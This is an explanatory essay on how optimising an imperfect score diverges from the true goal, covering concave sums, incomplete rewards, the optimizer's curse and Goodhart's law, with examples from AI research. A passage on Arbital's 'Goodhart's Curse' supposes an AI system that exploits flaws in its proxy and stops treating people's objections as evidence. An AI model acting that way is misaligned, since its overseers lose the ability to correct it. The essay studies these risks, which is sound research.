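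With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, for example, staying on the left for 100 turns earns 51 points on average. Shuttling back and forth earns only about 25, because the robot spends half its time in the middle. Armstrong argues that even someone who values only the right square would have agreed to let the robot stay on the more likely square before learning which one that was, although it may seem unfair that a difference of 0.02 decides where it stays. Such a person would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a certainty of getting a quarter.

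The college's ten hours work the same way if every hour of tutoring really is worth the same. Suppose the true weights are 0.51 for tutoring and 0.50 for advice, but the ranking reverses them. The college then spends all its time on the less valuable activity and loses 0.1 points out of 5.1, or about 2%. The extreme split does serious harm only when the goal has diminishing returns and the score does not.

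Armstrong thinks this is why people fear such outcomes. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both, although a linear scale could rate them equally. When he gives the robot's two squares even very weak diminishing returns, the best policy is to keep going back to both. His other conditions are that the true goal is among the candidates the optimiser considers, that its probability is not unfairly low, and that the candidates have comparable scales. Without comparable scales, the optimiser puts all its effort into the candidate that is easiest to push to a huge number.

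A commenter on the post notes that the rate at which returns diminish may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate can cause milder versions of the same problem. Averaging over several possible rates does not obviously help, because the candidate with the slowest decline produces the largest numbers and dominates the average. Armstrong suggests rescaling the candidates first, which would reduce the problem, though he says elsewhere in the post that every standard way of rescaling introduces some distortion.

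### Bending the fields before adding them

A designer can build diminishing returns into a score by passing each field through a concave function, one whose slope falls as its input rises, before adding the results. The most cautious relative of this idea is maximin, which scores an outcome by its worst field alone. Maximin gives the three buses 0, 4 and 0 and so picks the compromise, but it also rates (4, 4) as highly as (4, 100). Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, look for something in between. Their preferred function is

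f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above zero, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

A gain of 3 adds 1.4 to the total, while a loss of 3 subtracts 19.1. The three buses score 2.4, 3.2 and 2.4, so the compromise again has the highest score.

Smith and colleagues tested the function on small grid worlds in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent receives one field for finishing a task quickly and another for avoiding side effects. A third measure, hidden from the agent, represents the goal. In Doors, the quickest route takes six moves but leaves doors open, and a route that closes them takes eight. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the shorter method leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. In the two Bottles tasks, the agent may drop a bottle while carrying two. The table gives the hidden measure after training. The table's threshold method reduces side effects to a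 set level before taking speed into account. The last column shows runs in which Smith and colleagues multiplied the side-effect field by 100.

| Task | Plain sum | Concave sum | Threshold method | Plain sum, side effects × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

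The concave sum clearly beats the plain sum on two tasks and mostly fails on Sokoban. But the last column shows that a plain sum with a heavier weight on side effects scores within a tenth of a point of the best method on every task, which weakens the case for the concave sum. A large enough weight is sufficient in these small worlds because they have few intermediate outcomes.

The concave sum is somewhat tolerant of badly scaled fields. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 100, the concave sum still scored 36 on Breakable Bottles and 43 on Doors, while the plain sum scored 16 and 25. But when they instead divided the side-effect field by 100, the concave sum fell to 7 on Breakable Bottles, below the plain sum's 26.

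Another of their experiments is closer to the example of the ten hours. An agent moves between a food square, which adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 drink at each step, and a drink square, which adds 0.02 drink and removes 0.018 food. Each step on the food square therefore raises a plain sum by 0.01, and each step on the drink square raises it by 0.002, so the best policy is to stay on the food square while drink runs down without limit. The agent with the linear sum settled on one resource. The agent with the concave sum kept visiting both, spending 57% of its time on the drink square, 11% on the food square, and the rest on the empty square between them.

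The exact curve matters too. When Smith and colleagues added a square with very valuable gold, an agent using an older function that levels off completely for large gains spent 40 of the last 5,000 steps there. An agent using their own function, which keeps rising slowly, spent 258 steps there.

### What a concave sum still requires

Concave functions still need weights. Smith and colleagues designed their curve for fields that mostly lie between −3 and 3, so someone has to put each field on that scale, and the choice of scale works much like a weight. An earlier version, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), includes a scaling factor for each field, which a person or a learning method would supply, but these are all 1 in the experiments. The paper presents the approach as a middle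 way between a linear sum, which is too simple, and fully learning people's preferences, which could take an impractical amount of data.

The designer also has to decide what counts as zero, which affects the ranking here but not in a linear sum. Under the function above, the outcomes (3, 0) and (1, 1) tie at 1.39. If the designer raises the standard by one point on both fields, they become (2, −1) and (0, 0), and the second scores much higher. Lowering it by one point instead makes them (4, 1) and (2, 2), and the first scores higher, by 2.30 to 2.20. Zero is a natural reference point for a field such as harm done, but the choice is less obvious for teaching quality or a passenger's comfort.

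With many fields, a function that punishes losses this heavily can also make every action look bad, so that doing nothing gets the best score. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis. They suggest that the system ask a person for help whenever the concave sum rules out an action that a linear sum would have chosen and no other usable plan remains. They also hope that spreading the pressure over several fields, with none allowed to dominate, would reduce the effects of Goodhart's law, but they leave that for later research.

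### Language models with two amounts to balance

A balanced score helps little if the system does not act on it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played simple 100-step text games, ten times each, and saw its separate rewards after every step.

In one game, the model had two unbounded objectives, A and B, and could divide up to ten units between them at each step. It received a logarithmic reward for each total, so returns diminished, and a penalty if the totals drifted apart. In one run, Claude began sensibly with splits such as 3 and 7 or 6 and 4. It then moved through 7 and 3, 8 and 2, and 9 and 1, and from step 11 in the published log, it gave all ten units to A. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. Under the game's formula, the logarithmic rewards came to about 254 points, compared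 with 337 for an even split, and the penalties for imbalance to more than 21,000. GPT-4o mini did much the same in another run, although its instructions included a hint about balancing.

In a second game, the objectives were bounded, and the model had to keep two quantities near a target of 100. In several runs, GPT-4o mini did this for a while and then began to push one quantity up without limit. In the most extreme example, it increased its dose by five units at almost every step, and that quantity finished nearly 11,000 above the target while the other stayed within a few units of it. Both models usually succeeded when they had only one quantity to control.

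Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their printed examples to illustrate failures and do not report how often each kind occurred. Some runs went well from start to finish. The results show that these models could drift to an extreme after a good start, but they provide little evidence about the much stronger models released since.

The cause is also uncertain. One of the paper's four hypotheses is that developers train models on linear sums of rewards, so the models habitually choose corner solutions, and that training on concave sums would help. The logs only weakly support this. A model that added up the rewards it saw would have stopped at once, because the penalties were far larger than the gains. If it had instead added up the raw units in the first game, every split of the ten would have given the same total. Another hypothesis, that the models copy the pattern of their own recent answers,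 better fits a sequence such as 7 and 3, 8 and 2, 9 and 1.

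## Values the sum leaves out

A concave score can balance only the fields it contains. The college magazine has no field for fees, so bending the curves for test results and small classes does nothing to keep fees down. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a score that leaves something out to an incomplete contract. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has no clause about rotten peas or a hurricane that wipes out the crop. The parties may not have thought of these events, found it too expensive to write everything down, or dropped conditions that no court could check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect gaps in AI rewards to be routine and largely unavoidable because designers face similar limits. Law and custom fill many of the gaps in human contracts, but an AI system has no such support unless someone builds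 it in.

### Where the resources go

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when omitting values from a score makes maximising it harmful. In their model, L attributes describe the state of the world, and the true utility function U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the optimiser can reach a state s only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The score depends on fewer than L of the attributes, and can be a weighted sum or any other continuous function that rises with each attribute it includes. The optimiser moves the world through feasible states until the score approaches its highest possible value.

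Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the attributes that the sum leaves out "unmentioned". They prove (Theorem 1) that if the optimiser settles in a state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a recommender system has settled while the diversity of its content, which has no field in the score, is still above its minimum. More of any attribute takes more resources, so cutting diversity slightly frees some, which the optimiser can use to increase a field such as ad revenue by a small amount. The cut doesn't lower the score and the extra revenue raises it, so a feasible state with a higher score exists. This contradicts the assumption that the system had settled.

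This proof does not depend on the weights or the shape of the score, so better weights and concave functions leave the result unchanged. Neth points out that true utility does not have to rise with the fields, so the theorem also covers a field that only correlates with the goal. If a college wants happy graduates but the score counts donations, and both take staff time, maximising donations eventually takes all the staff time away from making graduates happy. Neth suggests this is one reason correlations disappear under optimisation pressure.

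### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommendation system. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, the designers use a score that adds only revenue and engagement quality. To represent limits on users' attention and screen space, the model requires the squares of the four attributes to add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the highest possible true utility is 20, with each attribute at 5.

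Suppose the system starts as a chronological feed at (2, 2, 6.5, 6.5), with little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being. The values sum to 17 and their squares to 92.5, which leaves a little slack. The table shows an optimiser that raises revenue and engagement quality at the same rate and cuts the other two attributes only when it has to.

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | True total |
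|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 4 | 17 |
| 2.78 | 6.5 | 5.57 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.88 | 1.62 | 13.77 | 17 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

The designers' true utility rises at first, and on this path the optimiser passes through the state where it is highest. When the score reaches 97% of its maximum, true utility is still no lower than at the start. It then falls by 2.9 points as the score gains its last 0.37 points.

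Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with a quantity they call sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In this example, the sensitivity of each attribute equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.25 for revenue and 0.08 for diversity, so moving resources from diversity to revenue increases utility. When all four attributes are at 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1 and no trade helps. With revenue at 7 and diversity at 1, the sensitivities are 0.07 and 0.5, so moving another unit of resources from diversity to revenue loses seven times as much utility as it gains.

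However, the early improvement is not guaranteed. The model does not restrict the path, so an optimiser could wipe out diversity immediately for a tiny gain in revenue. The total might then never rise above 17.

Reweighting the two fields cannot help, because equal weights already give the highest total that a score with these two fields can reach. Doubling the weight on revenue, for example, leads to (8.94, 4.47, 0, 0), with a total of 13.4. Adding fields raises the total. A score with equal weights on k of the four attributes leads to a total of 10√k, which is 10 for one field, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. With three fields, the designers end up slightly better off than at the start, although the fourth attribute has fallen to zero, so Theorem 1 alone does not prove that an incomplete score does harm.

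A score can rise with every attribute people care about and still lead to a bad result if it trades the attributes off at the wrong rates. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove that if the feasible set is bounded, then for any point on the Pareto front, even the one people like least, some score of this kind leads there. For example, a restaurant system trained to increase both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction could sacrifice satisfaction completely. In the recommender, a score with a weight of 0.97 on revenue and 0.01 on each of the other attributes leads to a total of 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 from the score that leaves two attributes out. Including every attribute does at least ensure that the result lies on the Pareto front, so the optimiser does not waste resources.

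### When the loss has no limit

In the recommender example, diversity can't fall below zero. Theorem 2 concerns what happens if an unmentioned attribute can fall much further. It depends on the condition that, for every level of utility u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u is compact, which means closed and bounded. This set includes states that don't meet the minimums. Roughly, a change that goes far enough in any direction must either violate C(s) ≤ 0 or bring utility below u.

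If the condition holds, maximising any incomplete score will end with utility at or below any given level u if the minimum for an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the condition fails, there is an incomplete score, and a way of maximising it, for which utility keeps returning to some fixed level however low the minimums are.

The proof of the main direction extends the small trade from Theorem 1. Among all the feasible states with a utility of at least u, one has the highest score, and compactness guarantees that such a state exists. From there, the optimiser can cut the unmentioned attribute a little further, provided its minimum is low enough, and spend the resources on a field. The new state has a higher score than any state with a utility of at least u. An optimiser that keeps raising the score must therefore eventually leave all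 of those states behind. (If no feasible state reaches u at all, there is nothing to prove.)

The recommender does not strictly meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as a case that does. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, and the optimiser would stop at zero.

An example from Neth fits the theorem better. It has two attributes, x for happiness and y for beauty. True utility is x + y, the limit on resources is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the score contains only x. The best feasible state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a true utility of about 6.64. Neth sets both minimums at zero, as in the first row of the table. The other rows show what happens if beauty can fall below zero.

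| Minimum of y | Final x | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Happiness can never exceed 4.33, however far the optimiser lowers beauty. After the first few points, each further point of beauty lost adds almost no happiness, and only the minimum limits how far the total can fall.

Compactness fails when such trades stay worthwhile however many are made. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the score contains only y. Each point moved from x to y raises true utility by one, so the designer should want x driven to its minimum, however low that is.

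Diminishing returns and rising costs make compactness more likely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if utility and cost are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, if each extra unit of an attribute costs at least a fixed positive amount, and if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. They also show that, in theory, holding the unmentioned attributes fixed or updating the score as the sensitivities change can avoid the harm.

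### Neth's argument and the balance conditions

Neth turns these results into a short argument against maximising an incomplete score:

1. Maximising the score drives every unmentioned attribute to its minimum.
2. It is bad if every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum.
3. Therefore, maximising the score is bad.

Theorem 1 establishes the first premise if its assumptions about resources hold. The second premise needs separate support, because an attribute can matter even when the best state has it at its minimum. In Neth's example, the unmentioned attribute x takes so many resources that the best feasible state contains none of it. The resource constraint is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20 and true utility is x + 2y. At x = 0, a unit of resources already adds a third more utility when used on y than on x, so leaving x out of the score does not reduce the true utility achieved.

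Compactness was supposed to rule out good outcomes like this, but Neth has two objections to it. One is that the harm in Theorem 2 depends on very low minimums, which the real world may not have. In his example with happiness and beauty, maximising x leads to a total of 4.25. Someone who starts at (3, 3), with a total of 6, loses 1.75, while someone who starts at (2, 2), with a total of 4, gains 0.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why maximising x lowers the total in one and raises it in the other.

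Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function that is bounded below, meaning one with a limit to how bad things can get. If every state has a utility of at least zero, the set in the definition contains all the affordable states, including those in which some attribute is arbitrarily low, so it is not compact. Neth shows that the same problem can arise with such a function by replacing x + y in the example with 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states in the same order, and maximising x from (3, 3) still lowers utility, from 0.998 to 0.986, even though compactness no longer holds.

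Neth proposes two other conditions to support the second premise. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. Theorem 1 then implies that maximising the score cannot lead to the best state. The condition holds in the example, where the best state has 3.32 of each attribute and the shortfall is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39 points. Neth uses this difference to decide whether a better score is worth obtaining. If finding the true utility function and maximising it would use up the equivalent of 2 points, the designer should do it, but not if it would use up 3.

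A state that falls short of the best may still be an improvement, as it is when starting from (2, 2). Actual Balance, a stronger condition, requires that some unmentioned attribute is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current one. When this condition holds, maximising the score eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. It holds from (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty has a total above 4.25, but fails from (2, 2).

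Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since Theorem 1 already establishes that the attribute ends at its minimum. But it replaces an abstract condition with a question people can try to answer, such as whether a feed with no diversity would be worse than today's, however much revenue and engagement improved. This is an advantage when nobody can write down the utility function, because answering takes only a judgement about which states are better, whereas compactness depends on a numerical scale for utility.

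As stated, Actual Balance is also stronger than the argument needs. In the recommender, a feed with no well-being could still total 17.3, with the other three attributes at 5.77 each, and so could a feed with no diversity. Both exceed the starting total of 17, so the condition fails, even though maximising the two-field score clearly does harm. The argument only needs every feasible state with all the unmentioned attributes at their minimums to be worse than the present. With both diversity and well-being at zero, the total cannot exceed 14.1, so this weaker condition holds.

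None of these results establishes how soon the harm arrives. Neth acknowledges that they concern the long run, and that other agents or unrelated events, which the model leaves out, might stop an optimiser from ever reaching the minimums.

### Values that are hard to pull apart

The doubtful step in the proof of Theorem 1 is the assumption that an optimiser can lower one attribute, keep everything else fixed and use the freed resources to raise one of the score's fields. Real optimisers choose actions, and most actions affect many attributes at once. A college that hires more teachers to raise its share of small classes also gives students more time with their professors, although the ranking has no field for that. The more fields a score has, the harder it should be to raise all of them without also raising the attributes it leaves out.

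The model excludes such links by assumption. If increasing any attribute takes more resources, cutting one always frees resources for another. In the economics of incentives, this trade-off is only one possibility. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarises the usual distinction, in which two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes that effort easier.

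Complements can change the result. Suppose a bakery cares about its sales a and the quality k of its bread, but its score contains only sales. If the limit on resources is a² + k² ≤ 36, the model applies, and maximising sales leads to a = 6 and k = 0. Now suppose good bread makes selling easier, so that the limit is a² + k² − 1.6ak ≤ 36. Sales still cannot exceed 6 if quality is zero, but they can reach 10 if quality is 8. Maximising sales therefore gives a + k = 18, about 95% of the highest possible total of about 19, even though the score omits quality. Theorem 1 does not apply here because raising an attribute no longer always uses more resources.

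These links may hold only for an optimiser of limited ability. In the college example, capping classes at 19 scored higher than hiring teachers, but a college that hadn't thought of the cap would have hired teachers and helped its students. On this view, each level of capability has its own margin of error. A score within that margin leads to good results because the optimiser cannot find ways to raise the fields by sacrificing everything else. A more capable optimiser finds more of these ways, so its margin is smaller.

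*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) presents a model in which such a margin can be calculated. A teacher grades students on a weighted sum of test and homework marks but wants them to learn the material, which the sum does not include. Students can raise both marks by studying, or raise only one by cheating on the test or looking up the homework answers online. Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to each mark, while an hour of either kind of cheating adds 5 points to one of them. With a weight of w on the test and 1 − w on homework, an hour adds 3 points to the grade if the student studies, 5w if the student cheats on the test, and 5(1 − w) if the student looks up the homework answers. Studying is therefore the best choice when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. The next table repeats the calculation for more effective cheating.

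| Points per hour of cheating | Weights on the test that make studying the best choice |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 5.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 6 | none, though studying ties with cheating at 0.50 |
| 7 | none |

At 7 points per hour, a student who replaces an hour of study with half an hour of each kind of cheating gains 3.5 points on both marks instead of 3. No weights can make studying the better choice, because cheating now gives higher marks on everything the teacher can see. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that an evaluator can induce a given pattern of effort exactly when people cannot convert it into other kinds of effort that score better. They also prove that if some rule that rises with the fields can induce that pattern, a weighted sum can too. So in their model, if no weighted sum gets students to study, a more elaborate grading formula won't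 either, and the teacher has to measure something new or make cheating harder.

### How wide the margin is

Cross and colleagues show that testing how often the score agrees with people's judgements does not keep a designer inside the margin in the worst case. In one of their examples, a system controls two railway switches, each of which can send a train straight on or make it turn. The system assigns three of the four combinations the same values as its designers do, but assigns the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. They then prove that for a continuous and bounded set of states, no level of agreement short of perfection rules out such a score. The proof adds a spike to the true utility function at its lowest point, thin enough for the resulting score to pass any test based on sampling states.

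Cross and colleagues call the score with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural of the scores that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Their theorems show only that disastrous scores exist. They say that estimating how likely training is to produce one would require further assumptions about which scores training is biased towards. But a high rate of agreement on ordinary states is weak evidence about the few states that a strong optimiser will select.

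A different approach is to ask how detailed a score has to be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure the information a score contains about the designer's true preferences, in bits. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises the score without restraint. For the result to be acceptable on average, they prove that

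information in the score ≥ D / p

where p describes how reachable outcomes are. For any single outcome, they take the highest probability with which the agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the largest such average. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin tosses, one with the lowest acceptable value as its probability of heads, and the other with a probability close to the value that comes from maximising an arbitrary score. If these are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the score needs at least 2.3 million bits of information about what the designer wants.

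The division by p reflects the need for alternatives. If the agent probably cannot reach one good outcome, the score has to identify others, and the list grows as each outcome becomes less likely to be attainable. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far out of reach. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. A weaker optimiser needs much less information. They prove that, under mild conditions, with any amount of information, however small, there is a score that improves on uninformed behaviour if the agent maximises it gently enough.

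The bound assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is nearly the opposite of the view that good things tend to go together. People who learn that one blackout is bad can infer a lot about other blackouts. Marklund and colleagues concede this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value. They argue that the number of groups needed would still be huge, because outcomes in a group tend to be similar, and when one is out of reach, the rest usually are too. This argument is informal and concerns an extreme case, in which values are identical within a group and unrelated between groups.

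### What each side would have to show

To expect serious harm from an incomplete score in a particular case, one must show that losing the unmentioned attributes would outweigh any gain in the scored fields (the balance conditions), and that the optimiser can actually raise the score at the expense of those attributes. Theorem 1 assumes the second condition, so it is not evidence for it. The cap on class sizes and the chains of sulphur atoms that maximise penalised logP show that even modest optimisers can sometimes raise a score this way. But both scores had only a few fields, and a score that reflects hundreds of attributes might be much harder to exploit.

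Anyone who relies on values staying correlated has to show that they do so among all the outcomes the optimiser can find, not just those people have already seen. For AI systems, they would also have to show that scores become more accurate fast enough to stay within a shrinking margin of error. This may be possible, since a system that is better at other tasks may also be better at learning what people want. But these models don't determine whether its ability to learn what people want will improve faster than its other abilities.

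Markets could provide some evidence about how quickly the margin shrinks. Companies compete for profit, customer ratings and good reviews, which leave out some of what buyers want. If, after decades of competition, the products that score best also serve buyers well, the margin is probably fairly wide for an optimiser as strong as a market. If those products routinely fail in ways that buyers and reviewers find hard to notice, the margin is already narrow.

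## How maximisation selects measurement error

Even a score that leaves nothing out contains measurement error, and a search for the highest score favours options whose error happens to be positive. The simplest model writes the score S as the true utility U plus an error E:

S = U + E

Suppose a college scores applicants for a lectureship on one trial lecture, and each score is the sum of ability U and luck E. U and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, luck contributes as much as ability to a high score, so an applicant who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2. For other variances, the expected ability is the score multiplied by Var(U)/(Var(U) + Var(E)).

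| Applicants | Average score of the winner | Average ability of the winner | Average ability of the best applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

On average, the winner's score overstates their ability, and the gap more than doubles as the pool grows from 10 applicants to 1,000. The winner's ability also more than doubles, so the college still gains from seeing more applicants.

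Auctions produce the same disappointment, which economists call the winner's curse. If every bidder makes an honest but imperfect estimate of an item's worth, the highest bid probably comes from someone who overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) extends this to any choice among uncertain estimates. If three projects are all worth 0 and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, as a correction to the paper confirms (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Errors are then less likely to determine which project looks best.

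Picking the highest estimate does more harm when some estimates have larger errors than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an Arbital article on AI alignment, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by $2, and five lose $20 each, with estimates typically off by $100. The action with the highest estimate is a losing one about 90% of the time.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior expectation, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. In Arbital's example, the true values have an average of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. Given this prior, a reliable estimate of $12 becomes $11.70 and an unreliable estimate of $100 becomes −$2.70, which puts the good action first. When all the estimates are equally unreliable, as with the lecturers, the correction moves every estimate closer to the average but doesn't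 change the ranking. Arbital warns that the remedy depends on the prior and the error sizes being right, since a wide search will also find the options for which they are wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of this effect with Goodhart's law. A powerful AI system that maximises a proxy for human values will tend to find options where the proxy is too high, because it searches for high scores. This happens without any intent to cheat. A system that can search more options can find smaller flaws in the proxy.

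Arbital argues that a system can still go wrong if it treats its score as an estimate of human values and improves the estimate as it learns, because somebody has to define what it is estimating. In Arbital's example, the designers define values in terms of human brains. At first the system has little information about brains, so it treats people's objections as evidence and behaves cautiously. Later it scans a brain, concludes that the definition favours giving everyone heroin, and stops treating objections as evidence.

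According to Arbital, nobody had convincingly written out the conditions for the curse. It credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with pointing out that in the normal case, which includes the lecturers, choosing the highest score is still the best strategy.

### Four ways a score can come apart from the goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The lecturers illustrate the regressional one, in which selecting for a high score also selects for luck. The paper calls this mechanism unavoidable for any inexact measure. It occurs even when the relationship between score and goal stays the same.

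In the extremal mechanism, the proxy relates to the goal differently at high scores than at ordinary ones. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so a formula that predicts storm damage well from moderate readings fails for the highest ones. The sulphur chains that maximise penalised logP may be another example, if the formula for logP works only for ordinary molecules.

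Causal failures come from the designer's own actions. A company can use accurate measurements to find the windiest valley, then build so many windmills there that the wind drops and the measurements no longer hold. A teacher who raises marks by altering the mark book also causes such a failure, because the pupils know no more than before.

In the adversarial mechanism, someone with different aims exploits the score. The usual example is a story about colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

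The mechanisms often occur together, but they need different fixes. More precise measurement reduces regressional error but doesn't stop people breeding cobras. Data from stormy days would correct the wind formula, but the windmill company needs to know how windmills affect wind, which it can't learn from valleys without windmills. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional mechanism is not a case of Goodhart's law. The lecturer example gives this view some support, because the trial lecture remains the best available guide however strictly the college selects.

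### When more selection stops helping

Whether selection keeps helping depends on how often very large errors occur and whether they coincide with bad outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results for several kinds of error, all independent of the goal. With normal errors, the probability falls extremely fast as size increases, and selection keeps helping. With exponential errors, each further unit of size cuts the probability by the same factor, and the benefit levels off. With power-law errors, each doubling of size cuts the probability by the same factor, so huge errors are much more common. Selection then helps at first, but further selection reverses the gains.

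The table compares three kinds of error for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each has a standard deviation of 0.075, so each score has a correlation of 0.97 with the goal. Under the power law, an error twice as large is 5.7 times as rare.

| Options kept, by score | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, exponential error | Average goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
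| top 53% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| top 6% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| top 1.1% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| top 1 in 1,200 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| top 1 in 17,000 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| top 1 in 500,000 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.52 |

A designer who looked only at the first three rows could not tell the scores apart. The difference comes from how quickly larger errors become rare. To score above 10, an option with a goal of 1 needs an error above 9, and an option with a goal of 0 needs an error above 10. Under this power law, an error above 9 is 1.3 times as likely as one above 10, so good options pass only slightly more often than worthless ones. Under the exponential distribution, it is about 670,000 times as likely. That ratio is the same for errors of 2 and 3, so raising the cut-off further does not change the advantage of good options. Under the normal distribution, the ratio keeps growing, so the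 best options continue to gain as the cut-off rises.

If the error is independent of the goal, selecting by score does no worse on average than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between score and goal is ρ, keeping less than a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options may be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 would justify keeping about the top half, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is often too cautious. For the scores in the table it is 26%, but even with power-law error, the average goal value keeps improving until only about the top 6% are kept.

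If the goal follows a power law with a heavier tail than the error's, the very highest scores come mostly from options that do very well on the goal, and the correlation between score and goal among them approaches 1. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top options turns negative, but this can take a long search. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical examples, the correlation turns negative only at around the top one in four million. When they simulated log-normal error, whose logarithm is normal, the average goal rose, fell and then rose again to a new high, but they could not prove this and doubt how robust it is.

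### Errors that depend on the goal

Independence between the error and the goal is a strong assumption, because unusually bad outcomes may also be unusually hard to measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selection can then do unlimited harm, even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. In their construction, worse outcomes have heavier-tailed errors, so as the required score rises, the options that pass come increasingly from the worst outcomes.

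Measuring exceptional applicants more accurately can also make the highest scores less informative. Suppose luck in the trial lecture has a standard deviation of 2 for every applicant. Someone who scores 10 then has an expected ability of 2. Now suppose the college measures ability perfectly for anyone above 1 or below −1, and keeps the old error for everyone in between. A true ability of 10 is so rare that a score of 10 nearly always comes from an applicant between −1 and 1 with a lucky error, so the expected ability falls below 1.

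Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence in two cases. If goal and error are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal at a high score is approximately the score multiplied by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is one half, as in the lecturer example. With a = 4 and b = 1, it is 0.8 if the errors are independent (c = 0), 0.71 if c = 1 and 1 if c = −1. The goal is assumed to vary more than the error, so the fraction is always positive and selection keeps helping. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative, but only if the score and the goal are negatively correlated among ordinary options, which a designer could discover before optimising.

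Majka and El-Mhamdi call the normal case "benign" because the goal keeps rising even as the correlation between score and goal among the selected options falls to zero. A falling correlation among those options is therefore weak evidence that selection has gone too far.

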